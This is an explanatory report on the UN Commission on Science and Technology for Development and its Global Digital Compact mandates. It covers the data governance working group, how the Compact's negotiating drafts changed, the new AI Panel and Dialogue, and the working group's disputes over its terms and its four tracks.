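# The UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development and its tasks under the Global Digital Compact

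## The Commission and what the Compact asks of it

The Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD) is a United Nations advisory body of 43 governments. It meets for one week a year in Geneva and advises the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), the main UN organ for economic and social matters. In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on how countries should cooperate over the internet, data and artificial intelligence (AI). In it, governments gave the Commission three tasks. The Commission must set up a working group on data governance, which means the rules and institutions that determine who may collect, use, share and move data, and on what terms. It must also consider how else it can help carry out the Compact, and contribute to a high-level review of the Compact that the Assembly will hold in the session opening in September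 2027.

### An advisory body

The UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD), which provides the Commission's secretariat, traces the Commission to a 1979 UN conference in Vienna, where governments created an Intergovernmental Committee on Science and Technology for Development (*About the CSTD*). In 1992, while reorganizing the UN's economic and social committees, the UN General Assembly turned this committee into a "functional commission" of ECOSOC, meaning a standing body with one field of work (resolution 46/235, *Restructuring and revitalization of the United Nations*). The new Commission had 53 members and was to meet for two weeks every two years. The Assembly defined its output as a report to ECOSOC "with policy options and recommendations".

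Most of that design has changed, though the line about output still holds. UNCTAD took over the secretariat in July 1993, and the Commission moved from New York to Geneva. Meetings became annual. The membership fell to 33 before ECOSOC added ten seats in 2006.

ECOSOC elects the members for four years and divides the seats by region. According to UNCTAD, Africa has eleven, Asia-Pacific nine, Latin America and the Caribbean eight, Eastern Europe five, and Western Europe and other states ten. Governments nominate experts to represent them. The terms of the United States and Canada end on 31 December 2026, and ECOSOC elected neither for the next term in the 2026 elections. Both will be without a seat when the Commission meets in April 2027 with data governance as its main theme. They can still attend and speak as observers, as Russia did in 2026 and Italy did on behalf of the European Union.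 Companies and civil society groups may also take part in discussions, but they have no seats. ECOSOC insisted in 2006 that "the intergovernmental nature of the Commission should be preserved".

The Commission's *Report on the twenty-ninth session* (2026) shows roughly what the Commission does in its week-long sessions. In April 2026, delegates held panels on two reports from the UN Secretary-General, one on science policy in the age of AI and one on digital development. They also held a round table of ministers. On the last day, they adopted two draft resolutions, recommended them to ECOSOC, and chose the theme for 2027. The chair presented the results to ECOSOC on 21 July 2026, according to UNCTAD's *Commission on Science and Technology for Development*.

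The Commission can debate, commission studies and draft resolutions, but it cannot make binding rules. Its draft resolutions have no standing until ECOSOC adopts them, and even then they are only recommendations to governments. Members can also distance themselves from passages they dislike. In April 2026 Guatemala, Paraguay and Ecuador dissociated themselves from one paragraph of the first draft resolution, and Brazil reserved its position on the technology transfer wording in the second. The Commission still adopted both texts.

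### The World Summit on the Information Society

The Commission has a role in the Compact because of an earlier UN process, the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which met in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. Governments wanted to spread the benefits of information technology to poorer countries, and in Geneva they set out fields of work called "action lines". One or more UN agencies now look after each action line. The summit also led to the Internet Governance Forum, an open meeting on internet policy for governments, companies, engineers and civil society.

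In March 2006 the Assembly asked ECOSOC to oversee the follow-up to WSIS and to review the Commission's mandate. Four months later, in resolution 2006/46, ECOSOC (2006) made the Commission its focal point for this work. It chose an existing body because it held that WSIS follow-up "should not require the creation of any new operational bodies". Since then the Commission has had a second mandate alongside its original one on science and technology. It reviews progress on the action lines, shares lessons and recommends next steps to ECOSOC. The Assembly completed its twenty-year review of WSIS, known as WSIS+20, in December 2025.

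### The Global Digital Compact

The UN General Assembly adopted the Compact without a vote on 22 September 2024 (UN General Assembly, *The Pact for the Future*, 2024). The Compact is Annex I to the Pact for the Future, a much wider declaration that the Assembly passed as resolution 79/1. Russia, Iran, North Korea, Syria and some others had proposed a last-minute amendment stressing national sovereignty and the primacy of talks between governments, but the Assembly decided not to act on it (UN News, *Pact for the Future*, 2024).

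In the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, governments set themselves five objectives:

1. to close digital divides and speed up progress on the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030;
2. to widen inclusion in the digital economy and its benefits;
3. to foster an open, safe and secure digital space that respects human rights;
4. to advance "responsible, equitable and interoperable" data governance;
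5. to enhance the international governance of AI.

Military uses fall outside all five. Many of the commitments have 2030 as their date.

When governments write "we commit" in the Compact, they are making a political promise, because the Compact is not a treaty. No state ratifies it, and no court or committee enforces it. Governments promised to implement it while "respecting national policies and priorities", which leaves each of them considerable discretion.

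When the Assembly "requests" something of the Commission, the Commission is expected to do it, because it belongs to ECOSOC, which works under the Assembly's authority. There is a precedent from 2006, when the Assembly also used "request" and ECOSOC acted within four months. Other verbs in the Compact are weaker. Governments "invite" or "encourage" those they prefer to leave free to decide, and they "call on" technology companies, over which the Assembly has no authority. These differences matter in the passages on the Commission because nearly all of its obligations depend on a single verb.

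### Data governance: paragraphs 48 and 49

Paragraph 48 contains the most concrete task. Governments "request" the Commission to establish a dedicated working group to hold "a comprehensive and inclusive multi-stakeholder dialogue on data governance at all levels". Multi-stakeholder means open to companies, civil society, academia and technical experts as well as governments. The Commission has created the group. Only governments sit on the Commission itself, but the group has 27 state and 27 non-state members, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD).

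The verb changes in the next sentence. Governments "encourage" the working group to report on its progress to the Assembly by no later than the eighty-first session, including on recommendations for "equitable and interoperable data governance arrangements". The recommendations "may include" four subjects:

- fundamental principles of data governance;
- proposals to help national, regional and international data systems work together, which is what "interoperability" means here;
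- ways of sharing the benefits of data;
- options for safe, secure and trusted data flows, including flows across borders.

Together, the two verbs create a firm obligation to set up the group, but none about how its work ends. If the Commission had declined to create the group, it would have ignored a request from the Assembly. Nobody breaks an undertaking if the group reports late, or reports only that its members disagree. The report can also leave out one of the four subjects without breaking one, since "may include" makes each of them optional.

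Governments also narrowed the subject of the dialogue by adding the words "as relevant for development" three times in paragraph 48 and once in paragraph 49. This keeps the dialogue within the Commission's field and gives any member grounds to object when discussion turns to, say, police access to data. However, the phrase is so vague that almost any question about data could be said to bear on development.

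The reporting line is also unusual. The Commission normally reports to ECOSOC, but paragraph 48 has the working group report to the Assembly, two levels up. The Commission's second draft resolution, proposed in April 2026, would instead have ECOSOC "encourage" the Commission itself to report to the Assembly on the group's progress by the same session.

In paragraph 49 governments say they "will continue discussions in the United Nations, building on those outcomes", in pursuit of "common understandings" on data governance. They mention the work of other bodies and single out the UN Statistical Commission, which oversees international statistics. They do not mention a treaty or a negotiation, set a date, or say where in the UN the talks should take place. The paragraph does not reserve the subject for the Commission on Science and Technology for Development, though that body may well be the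 natural host.

### Helping to carry out the Compact: paragraphs 70 and 71

In the single sentence of paragraph 70, governments recognize the Commission's role in reviewing WSIS follow-up and "request" it to consider how it can "contribute further" to carrying out the Compact. "Request" is again the strong verb, but governments request only consideration, which a single agenda item could satisfy. The paragraph sets no deadline and doesn't require the Commission to report its conclusions to anyone. However, it also sets no limit on what the Commission may propose, and "further" implies that governments already regarded its WSIS work as a contribution.

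The next paragraph, 71, directly affects the Commission's work, although it doesn't mention the Commission. To track progress, governments asked the Secretary-General for an "implementation map" showing what UN agencies and others were contributing to the Compact. They asked for the map to be included in the progress report on WSIS, ahead of the WSIS+20 review. Under ECOSOC's 2006 resolution, the Secretary-General reports to the Commission on how the summit's outcomes are being carried out, so the Commission would now receive information about the Compact in a report it was already going to discuss.

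### The high-level review: paragraph 74

In paragraph 74, the Assembly "decide[s]" to convene a high-level meeting on the Compact during its eighty-second session. This is its firmest verb, used because the meeting is on its own calendar. The meeting will be based on a progress report by the Secretary-General, "with the input and meaningful ...". The Commission is the first stakeholder listed as an example, ahead of the Internet Governance Forum and the agencies in charge of the WSIS action lines.

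The Compact defines this task the least clearly of the three. It does not directly instruct the Commission to do anything, and governments did not specify whether the Commission's input should be a written report, a resolution or a speech by the chair. The President of the Assembly has to appoint two co-facilitators during the eighty-first session, one from a developing country and one from a developed country, to lead the talks on how the meeting will run. The Secretary-General's work starts earlier. The United Nations' public progress page, *Follow-up and review action 13*, lists 30 June 2026 as the milestone for starting to collect data for the report.

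Other UN bodies will also be involved. In paragraph 73, governments recognize a role for ECOSOC and the high-level political forum on sustainable development (the UN's yearly meeting on the 2030 goals) in reviewing progress on digital divides, and a role for the Human Rights Council in keeping the digital space open and safe. As a subsidiary body of ECOSOC, the Commission has a second, less direct way to contribute to the review.

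### Who owes what, and when

| Paragraph | Who | What | For whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | The Commission | Set up the working group ("request") | Participants in the data governance dialogue | No date |
| 48 | The working group | Report progress, including on recommendations ("encourage") | General Assembly | 81st session |
| 49 | Governments | Continue talks on data governance ("will") | No forum specified | No date |
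| 70 | The Commission | Consider how to contribute further ("request") | No recipient specified | No date |
| 71 | Secretary-General | Put an implementation map in the WSIS progress report ("request") | Governments and other stakeholders | Before the WSIS+20 review in 2025 |
| 74 | President of the General Assembly | Appoint two co-facilitators ("request") | General Assembly | 81st session |
| 74 | The Commission, among others | Give input to the high-level review | General Assembly | 82nd session |

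The Assembly's eighty-first session runs from September 2026 to September 2027, when the eighty-second opens. "By no later than the eighty-first session" could mean before that session began, but the more natural reading allows any date within it, which gives the working group until September 2027. The Commission next meets from 19 to 23 April 2027, and its provisional agenda includes a progress report from the working group. If the timetable holds, the Assembly will have the group's report before it considers the Compact as a whole.

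### No task on AI

The Compact's section on AI, paragraphs 50 to 63, does not mention the Commission or give it a task. Governments instead committed to creating two new bodies, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and asked the President of the General Assembly to start a separate process to design them.

The Commission can still discuss AI, because its 1992 mandate covers science and technology in general. AI was the main theme of its April 2026 session, where the two co-chairs of the Global Dialogue, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, briefed it. The working group could also take up the data that goes into AI as part of its work on data governance, because in the passages leading up to paragraph 48, governments give the growing use of data "in artificial intelligence systems" as one reason common principles are needed.

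## How negotiators divided the work between existing and new bodies

In May 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed a Global Digital Compact in which the Commission had no task. When governments adopted the Compact sixteen months later, they assigned data governance to the Commission and AI to two new bodies. They seem to have settled most of this division between April and July 2024.

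### The Secretary-General's plan

In the UN policy brief *A Global Digital Compact* (2023), Guterres offered to convene an annual Digital Cooperation Forum, where governments, companies and civil society would review progress on the Compact but not negotiate. Existing bodies would keep their subjects, so the Internet Governance Forum would still handle internet governance. The new forum would look for gaps between the subjects these bodies covered. An advisory group of governments, UN bodies and others would help prepare its agenda. The UN Secretariat would write an annual report, and a public portal would collect UN data on digital developments. Guterres also proposed a separate high-level advisory body for AI.

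Guterres justified all this by arguing that digital policy discussions had been "fragmented and irregular", and that without a common framework UN and other bodies would keep duplicating each other's work. The forum would have done for the Compact roughly what the Commission does for WSIS, but with companies and civil society as full participants. Guterres mentioned the Commission only in an annex, in a list of existing bodies. He also asked governments to consider an advisory board's idea of a "Global Data Compact" by 2030, again with no role for the Commission.

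### Five drafts in five months

Two ambassadors, Anna-Karin Eneström of Sweden and Chola Milambo of Zambia, led the negotiations as co-facilitators. They circulated the first full text, known as the zero draft, at the start of April 2024 and revised it four times by the end of August. They had already dropped the annual forum and proposed reviews by the General Assembly instead.

| Text | Data governance | Further work for the Commission | Review of the Compact | AI |
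|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, April | The Commission and the UN Statistical Commission convene a process to "develop and agree" standards | Digital economy and data governance ("invite") | Every two years from the 80th session | Panel and annual dialogue |
| Rev.1, May | Assembly co-facilitators open talks on a framework, aiming for consensus by 2030 | Digital economy ("invite") | Once, in the 81st session | Panel and contact group of government experts |
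| Rev.2, June | Assembly talks follow a dialogue in the Commission | Stronger working methods ("request") | 82nd session, frequency left open | Panel and annual dialogue of states |
| Rev.3, July | The Commission sets up a working group | No field specified ("request") | Once, in the 82nd session | Panel and dialogue open to all stakeholders |
| Final text, September | As in Rev.3 | As in Rev.3 | As in Rev.3, with the implementation map in the WSIS report | As in Rev.3 |

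The co-facilitators put Rev.3 under a "silence procedure", in which a text passes unless someone objects before a deadline. Many objected, including the EU, the G77 (the main negotiating group of developing countries), the United States, Canada and Australia, according to *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024), a blog analysis of the talks.

Rev.4 followed on 28 August. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a scholar of internet policy, reported in DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024) that it differed only slightly from Rev.3. Russia and some G77 members again objected under the silence procedure, mainly over human rights and internet shutdowns. In September Justin Fair, a US State Department official, told a mailing list in *Latest on GDC* (2024) that most delegations did not want to reopen the draft. Jordan Carter, another participant in the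 exchange, had seen a comparison showing two main changes, neither about the Commission. The Commission's tasks therefore probably did not hold up agreement after July.

### Data governance

In the United Nations zero draft, the co-facilitators invited the two commissions to convene a process on data standards that would prevent bias and human rights violations, and on common definitions and standards for reusing data for the public good. This task was narrower than the Commission's present mandate because cross-border data flows were covered in a separate section, which gave neither commission a role. But its intended result was more ambitious, because governments would have had to agree on standards rather than only discuss them.

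The United Kingdom doubted that pursuing common definitions and standards through the UN was the best use of "our collective energy", according to Digital Watch's automatic transcript of the 5 April meeting, *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* (2024). India wanted more discussion of how to set the standards and complained that the text on data flows neglected data sovereignty. The G77 and China, by contrast, called equitable international data governance a priority and welcomed the section devoted to it.

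In Rev.1, dated May 2024, the Compact's co-facilitators moved data governance from the Commission to the General Assembly and set a more ambitious goal. The President of the Assembly would appoint two co-facilitators to start deliberations "towards a framework for international data governance", with consensus by 2030. The two commissions' work would only be a basis for the talks. This would have suited governments that wanted worldwide rules, since all 193 UN members take part in the Assembly.

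Rev.2, which the United Nations issued on 26 June, contained a two-stage compromise. The Commission would first hold a dialogue on the principles of data governance. The Assembly would then open its own talks, by its eighty-first session at the latest. The co-facilitators also replaced "framework" with "arrangements", removed the 2030 target, and cut "international" from the title of the data objective.

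On 1 July the European Union (2024) welcomed the link to the Commission because the EU "cannot support an intergovernmental framework in that critical space", which is the clearest evidence of why negotiators made the link. In *Ambassadorial-level GDC meeting on rev2*, Denmark also welcomed the link and stressed the need for a multi-stakeholder approach.

Ten days later, the co-facilitators dropped the Assembly talks from the draft. The United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024) instead requested a working group under the Commission, in almost the words that governments later adopted. It removed "common standards" and legal liability from the possible subjects and added the sharing of benefits from data. It also repeatedly used the phrase "as relevant for development", while Rev.2 had a similar phrase only once.

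It is unclear who proposed the working group. The timing suggests that the EU got most of what it wanted, but the G77 also made some gains. The working group would report to the Assembly and could discuss benefit-sharing, and governments promised to continue talking about data in the UN afterwards. Some campaigners thought this was far too little. In August, the Indian non-profit IT for Change told the co-facilitators that Rev.3 had a "status-quoist vision of data governance" (*Input at the Virtual Consultation on Rev. 3*, 2024).

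### The Commission's wider role

In the zero draft, the co-facilitators invited the Commission to consider how to "contribute further", "especially" on the digital economy and data governance. They removed data governance in Rev.1, when they gave that subject to the Assembly. In Rev.2 they also removed the digital economy, changed "invite" to "request", and asked the Commission to consider how to strengthen its working methods. The point about working methods stayed in the text only until Rev.3.

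The Commission therefore has a firmer instruction than in April but less guidance on how to carry it out. Having less guidance may have helped the Commission, because a list of two fields could have given members a reason to reject proposals on anything else, including AI.

### From a two-yearly review to a single one

The zero draft proposed a follow-up process nearly as extensive as the one in the Secretary-General's plan. Governments and others would report every year through a portal, and the Secretary-General would write an annual report from 2025. Every two years the Assembly would hold a high-level review and adopt a "Progress Declaration" that governments had negotiated in advance. Milambo told delegates that the co-facilitators had looked to the UN's migration compact as a precedent. Singapore welcomed the two-yearly review because it would let political leaders guide the work.

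Switzerland objected most directly to the plan. According to Digital Watch, its delegate called it "an unnecessary new architecture" that duplicated WSIS mechanisms, including the Commission, and asked for "an in-depth rework" of the follow-up paragraphs. The United States wanted all follow-up to go through existing UN processes.

In Rev.1 the co-facilitators gave way to most of the complaints about duplication. They deleted the portal and the Progress Declaration and reduced the reviews to one. Because of the complaints, they also listed the Commission among the review's participants, which they had not done in April. In Rev.2 they replaced the annual reports with one report in preparation for the review. They left open how often the Assembly would repeat the review, then dropped that question in Rev.3.

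Governments made two more changes between 11 July and adoption on 22 September. Rev.3 had provided for stakeholders' "meaningful participation" in the review, and governments changed this to "input and meaningful participation". The added word gives the Commission grounds to make its own submission as well as attend. Governments also made the implementation map part of the Secretary-General's WSIS report. The map had previously been a separate document for governments and stakeholders to consider.

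### AI

The AI proposals also shrank, but the scientific panel and the dialogue both survived. In the zero draft, the co-facilitators proposed a panel that would report every six months and give early warning of dangers, and an annual dialogue among experts from civil society, academia, companies and government AI safety institutes. In Rev.1, they replaced the dialogue with a "contact group" of government experts. In Rev.2, they restored it as a meeting of states and had the panel report once a year. In Rev.3, they opened the dialogue to all stakeholders. By then they had stopped specifying how often the panel would report or the dialogue would meet. They had also dropped a proposed AI fund, which had a target of 100 million dollars at launch, and instead invited the Secretary-General to develop financing options.

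None of the drafts from April to July gave the Commission a role in AI. The most likely explanation is that the UN already had an established forum for data governance but not for AI. When Milambo presented the data proposals on 5 April, he said they built on work under way in the two commissions. For AI, he pointed to a recent Assembly resolution and to the advisory body the Secretary-General had already set up.

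Few governments rejected the AI proposals at that meeting. China wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance. The EU asked what the new bodies would add but was willing to discuss the panel. It repeated this position to the Commission twelve days later in its *Statement on behalf of the EU and its Member States* (2024). Singapore, speaking for a group of 55 small states, wanted to keep the text flexible until the advisory body finished its work. Costa Rica complained that the proposals did not go far enough because the panel and dialogue would inform decisions, but no body would make them.

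### The case for existing bodies

Nearly everyone said that new bodies should fill a gap. The G77 and China asked for this on 5 April, citing the cost and the UN's shortage of cash. Australia and Costa Rica asked for it too. Countries disagreed about where the gaps were, but they did not divide neatly into developing countries demanding new institutions and rich ones defending existing ones.

Japan also cited the cash shortage and wanted to match each commitment with an existing institution before considering a new one. Governments saved some money by cutting the portal and the repeated reviews. They also decided to hold the AI Dialogue alongside existing UN conferences. The saving on data governance is less obvious because the working group is a new body, with members to choose and meetings to run, although the Commission already had a secretariat.

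The EU, Switzerland, the United States and Canada worried about duplication. Canada was "deeply concerned" about the scale of the proposed institutions and suggested mapping existing initiatives first. Switzerland added that a more complicated system would exclude smaller countries, which cannot send people to every meeting. In response to these objections, governments removed most of the parallel mechanisms for follow-up. They kept the new AI bodies but made them lighter. The EU still thought there was more to do during the WSIS+20 talks, and in its *EU Statement* it told other governments that "we cannot afford parallel processes".

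The existing bodies' experience was also a factor. Canada credited WSIS and the Internet Governance Forum with "corporate memory", and Switzerland noted that the WSIS institutions had worked on digital governance for two decades. Neither put much emphasis on Geneva as a location. The co-facilitators had offered the city a liaison presence from a proposed UN digital office but removed it in Rev.1. Their decision to give the Commission the working group benefited Geneva far more than the liaison presence would have.

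Supporters also valued WSIS for its openness to companies, engineers and civil society. This argument applies better to the Internet Governance Forum than to the Commission, whose 43 members are all governments. If the EU objected to an intergovernmental framework, the Commission was an odd choice for data governance. The working group's mixed membership largely resolves this contradiction, though people from outside government still have no vote in the Commission that set it up.

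The views of non-governmental groups on the Commission itself are poorly documented. EuroDIG, a European forum on internet governance, found that Rev.1 recognized WSIS more strongly than the zero draft had, and reported much interest in what the Internet Governance Forum and the WSIS Forum would do in the follow-up. From the technical community, the Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.3 Matrix* (2024) assessed how Rev.3 would affect the internet and its multi-stakeholder governance. IT for Change complained that Rev.3 was "sidestepping the WSIS mandate" and wanted both more change on data and more respect for WSIS.

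### The case for new bodies

No speaker on 5 April raised the most obvious objection to the Commission, that 150 UN members have no seat on it. The 55 small states spoke in favor of building on existing structures, though the Alliance of Small Island States, which negotiates for many of the countries with the fewest seats in UN bodies, may have had its own view.

The commission's limited membership is still a problem. In Rev.3, the co-facilitators called for "the equal participation of all countries" in data governance but gave the dialogue to a subgroup of a 43-member commission. The group reports to the Assembly, but this only partly helps, because most governments will see the recommendations after others have drafted them. By contrast, governments chose to open the AI Dialogue to every state.

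A second argument against the Commission is that its remit is limited to development. Few governments, if any, seem to have made this argument publicly, but the phrase "as relevant for development" appears four times, which suggests that some wanted the limit observed. The limit is awkward for work on data, since privacy law and trade rules affect rich and poor countries alike, and it would have been similarly awkward for work on AI safety.

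Milambo himself said the pace of AI "requires action" if governments wanted solid foundations for governing it, and the proposals included "agile new arrangements". The six-monthly reports and early warnings would have fitted that description. Governments kept the bodies but dropped the reports and warnings, and the date set for the first Dialogue was almost two years after the Compact.

### The AI Panel and AI Dialogue since the Compact

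The General Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on how the two bodies would work, and the European Union (2025) thanked them at the Dialogue's launch meeting that September. The Panel's 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity and write an annual summary report for the Dialogue. They may describe evidence relevant to policy but may not prescribe what governments should do.

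The Assembly appointed the Panel's first members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. In April 2024 the United States had asked for "rigorous analysis" before the UN took on AI governance, but it had not opposed a panel outright. The Panel has slightly fewer members than the Commission, so it does not offer universal participation either, although every government had a vote on its members.

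The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first meeting for July 2026 in Geneva, alongside the AI for Good summit of the UN's telecommunications agency, and its second for 2027 in New York. As of late 2026, the Panel has its members and the date set for the Dialogue's first meeting has passed.

The Commission has few known links to these bodies. The Dialogue's co-chairs briefed the Commission in April 2026, but the Panel reports to the Dialogue and answers to the Assembly. The two tracks should meet at the Compact's high-level review, because the Assembly wants the second Dialogue's co-chairs to contribute to the review by seeking common understandings on AI governance.

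The Dialogue and the Commission's working group may conflict sooner over data. In its *EU Statement -- Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, delivered at an informal session on the Dialogue's themes, the EU argued that data governance "deserves explicit recognition" in the Dialogue because unequal access to data underlies inequality in AI. It also asked for frameworks on data-sharing, data sovereignty and shared public data. Those subjects overlap heavily with the working group's. In 2024 the EU had sent data governance to the Commission and warned against duplicate processes, but it was now asking for a second forum to cover the subject.

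## The working group on data governance

On 17 March 2025 the Commission's bureau, the officers who run it between sessions, decided that the working group would have 27 governments and 27 members from outside government. The group had eight meetings scheduled between May 2025 and November 2026. Members spent most of the first two meetings arguing about the group's rules, and they were still preparing their report when the eighth was due. As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have agreed on a report or sent one to the General Assembly.

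### Members and chairs

Seven of the governments are African, six are from Asia-Pacific, five from Latin America and the Caribbean, three from Eastern Europe, and six from Western Europe and other states, according to UNCTAD's *Working group on data governance at all levels*. The governments include China, India, Brazil, Germany and the United States. The other half of the group consists of eight people from business, eight from civil society, seven academics and four from the technical community. Microsoft, Alibaba, the Internet Society and IT for Change each have someone in the group.

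About thirty international organizations are observers, among them the World Trade Organization (WTO), the World Bank and the UN human rights office. Any other UN member state can attend as an observer. Observers may speak and make submissions, and from the first meeting the secretariat sent them the same drafts that members received. This access partly makes up for the Commission's limited membership, although the group does not need observers' consent to adopt anything.

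After consulting the bureau, the Commission appointed Péter Major of Hungary to chair the group. Muhammadou Kah, a Gambian ambassador, became vice-chair for the governments. The non-state members elected their own vice-chair, Claire Melamed of the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, with 23 of the 27 voting.

Major died before the November 2025 meeting. The bureau then nominated Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota, Brazil's ambassador to the WTO, as interim chair, according to Digital Watch's *UN CSTD WG on data governance*. The CSTD's *Provisional Agenda* (2025) for that meeting lists Patriota as both interim chair and co-leader of the work on benefit-sharing, and includes an item on electing a new chair. It is unclear whom members chose, if anyone.

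### How the terms of reference shrank

The bureau drafted the CSTD's *Suggested Terms of Reference* before the group first met. The document turned the Compact's optional subjects into tasks. The group would "develop fundamental principles of data governance", propose frameworks for interoperability, examine ways to share benefits fairly, and provide options for data flows. The bureau also added work that paragraph 48 does not mention, including a roadmap for international cooperation, a mid-term report, and a look at data sovereignty and "artificial intelligence-related data governance". All of it was to align with the 2030 Agenda, the UN plan that contains the Sustainable Development Goals.

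The CSTD's *Terms of Reference* (2025), which members adopted in July, contains almost none of this. It is under two pages long and states the mandate in a single sentence that refers to paragraph 48 without repeating its contents. The only report it requires is the progress report to the Assembly.

The CSTD's *Chair's Summary* (2025) of the May meeting largely explains the change. The United States said that governments should manage data nationally, in keeping with their sovereignty. It wanted the group to share information and help countries build capacity, not write universal principles or frameworks. It also refused any reaffirmation of the 2030 Agenda or the Sustainable Development Goals, and preferred one final report to an interim one.

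Canada, Switzerland, Indonesia, Brazil, Ecuador and Austria, among others, wanted to keep the Compact's language on the goals, equity and inclusion. The Gambia and Anita Gurumurthy, the director of IT for Change, also wanted to mention remedies for imbalances of power. Anthony Wong, a business member, argued that the group had no authority to amend paragraph 48, since it came from the Assembly.

Members ended up close to Wong's position. They cited paragraph 48 without quoting it, so they did not have to choose which of its words to repeat. The United States got terms that do not mention the Sustainable Development Goals. Its opponents kept all of paragraph 48, which lists principles first, and the group went on to work on principles. The short text therefore postponed the argument over the group's purpose.

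The argument also took time. Carl Gahnberg of the Internet Society, a member of the group, said many of his colleagues had hoped to settle the terms in the first afternoon, according to Digital Watch's *Decoding the UN CSTD Working Group on Data Governance online series* (2025). The secretariat had asked for volunteers to write three background papers, on how people define data, how they classify it, and what it contributes to development. More than twenty people volunteered, but Major stopped the work after some members objected that the group should agree on its terms first.

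The terms describe the 27 governments as "Member States of the CSTD" but do not specify what happens to a government that leaves the Commission, as the United States and Canada will at the end of 2026.

### The rule for disagreement

The group works by consensus, with a fallback that makes it harder for one member to block the report. If members disagree, they can agree on a description of their differences and put that in the report. If they can't agree on the description, the chair writes a "Chair's note", which must set out the competing views in a balanced way without labelling any of them a majority or minority view. Members may comment on the note, but the terms do not give them a veto over it.

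In May the United States insisted that members adopt by consensus everything the group published, including summaries of dissent. Austria, Switzerland and many others wanted a way to record divergent views, and their position prevailed.

Nick Ashton-Hart, a member from the consultancy APCO Worldwide, called the arrangement "modified consensus". He expected it to produce a report as interesting for its disagreements as for its agreements, with each disagreement explained where it arises and not in an annex. That seems right, but the Assembly will not learn from a chair's note whether a view had two supporters or fifty. The rule also suits a group in which governments and non-governmental members take part "on equal footing", because a head count would raise the question of whether Alibaba's vote should equal Indonesia's.

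### The four tracks

In July 2025 members divided the work into four tracks, one for each subject in paragraph 48. A government and a non-state member lead each track. These leaders sent questionnaires in August, and the secretariat summarized the answers for the September meeting.

| Track | Led by | What the leaders asked | Submissions by September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | Tanzania; Alejandro Saucedo (Zalando) | Which principles matter most, and how should they be balanced when they conflict? | 28 |
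| Interoperability | Indonesia; Renata Ávila (Open Knowledge Foundation) | What does interoperability cover, and what are its risks? | 31 |
| Benefit-sharing | Brazil; Nick Ashton-Hart (APCO Worldwide) | What counts as a benefit, and which rules affect who receives it? | 23 |
| Data flows | Ecuador; Wendy Hall (University of Southampton) | What supports safe flows across borders, and what obstructs them for developing countries? | 25 |

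The group kept the consultation open after September. Kah (2025) told the Commission in *Progress Report by the Vice-Chair of the Working Group on Data Governance* that 64 members and observers had contributed to one or more tracks by mid-November.

The secretariat's summaries mostly list ideas. *Why a cross-track approach is necessary* (Gurumurthy, 2026) shows the disagreements more clearly, since it quotes many of the individual submissions. Gurumurthy is a party to these disputes and chose the quotations to support an argument, so they are a better guide to what the positions are than to how many members hold each one.

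In *Data Governance Principles as Relevant to Development*, the secretariat had already compared principles from existing frameworks (34 frameworks, according to Gurumurthy (2025)). Consent, transparency, accountability and human rights came up repeatedly. The secretariat used the submissions to propose a baseline of principles centered on people and their rights, which sectors such as health, finance or agriculture could apply in different ways. It also listed conflicts between principles, such as openness and privacy.

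The deeper conflict is over who holds rights in data. Canada's submission relied on strong, enforceable protection of personal information. Iran argued that societies also have rights over the data they collectively produce, and that this data belongs to a country's whole population. Similarly, Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group, argued that one person's consent cannot adequately protect Indigenous knowledge. But Iran's version would strengthen governments, while Derechos Digitales wanted guarantees for communities.

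The secretariat treated interoperability as a matter of law, language and culture as well as technology. It found that countries lacked common standards and skills, and described ways for them to cooperate without making their rules identical. It also warned that interoperability could lower data protection standards and entrench dominant companies.

Few people seem to object to compatible technical formats. Derechos Digitales supports them because they make it easier to leave a dominant platform. The dispute is about making laws compatible. The International Chamber of Commerce wants countries to recognize each other's data protection rules. It thinks this would let data move between countries while each kept its own laws. Derechos Digitales fears that countries would converge on the weakest standard they could all accept, or on rules written by the economies that already profit most from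 data.

On benefit-sharing, the secretariat found support for counting social, cultural and environmental benefits as well as financial ones. It also found little research on who gains from data-driven innovation.

Finland wanted to give individuals control over their data, which it believes would reduce the power of a few large platforms. The ETC Group, which campaigns on technology and farming, said that farmers generate data but platform owners capture the value once they have combined it. Individual control might not solve that problem. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, wanted people and communities to receive something in return for the data taken from them.

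The secretariat listed legal tools already in use for cross-border data flows, including the transfer rules in the EU's data protection law and clauses in trade agreements that limit data localization (requirements to keep data inside a country). Developing countries faced inconsistent rules, weak infrastructure and unequal bargaining power, which could leave them exporting raw data and buying services that others built with it.

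Data flows are probably the hardest of the four subjects to agree on, because countries are already writing opposing rules into law. Canada seeks binding trade commitments against restrictions on data flows, with exceptions for legitimate public policy. Gurumurthy wants data flows kept out of trade negotiations altogether and defends localization as a legitimate development tool. Indonesia and Tanzania stressed the need to build up domestic infrastructure and integrate carefully. The International Chamber of Commerce said countries do not have to choose between data flows and national control. That may be true of many privacy rules, but a country that wants to keep data at home to help its own firms has to restrict data flows.

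### Whether to separate the tracks

Gurumurthy's main complaint, in a January 2026 paper, was that treating the four tracks separately hides the question common to all of them, which is who controls data and captures its value. Some companies can use an interoperability standard to gather more data, for example, even if it looks like a neutral technical improvement. Rules on data flows likewise determine how much benefit remains to be shared. Gurumurthy proposed organizing the discussion around three conflicts instead: individual against collective rights, common standards against diverse national approaches, and free flows against data sovereignty.

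In September 2025 Gahnberg also said there was "a ton" of overlap, and that people might have to make similar submissions to several tracks. Ávila worried that such a scattered process would disadvantage developing countries and non-state participants, because they had the most at stake and the least capacity to follow it.

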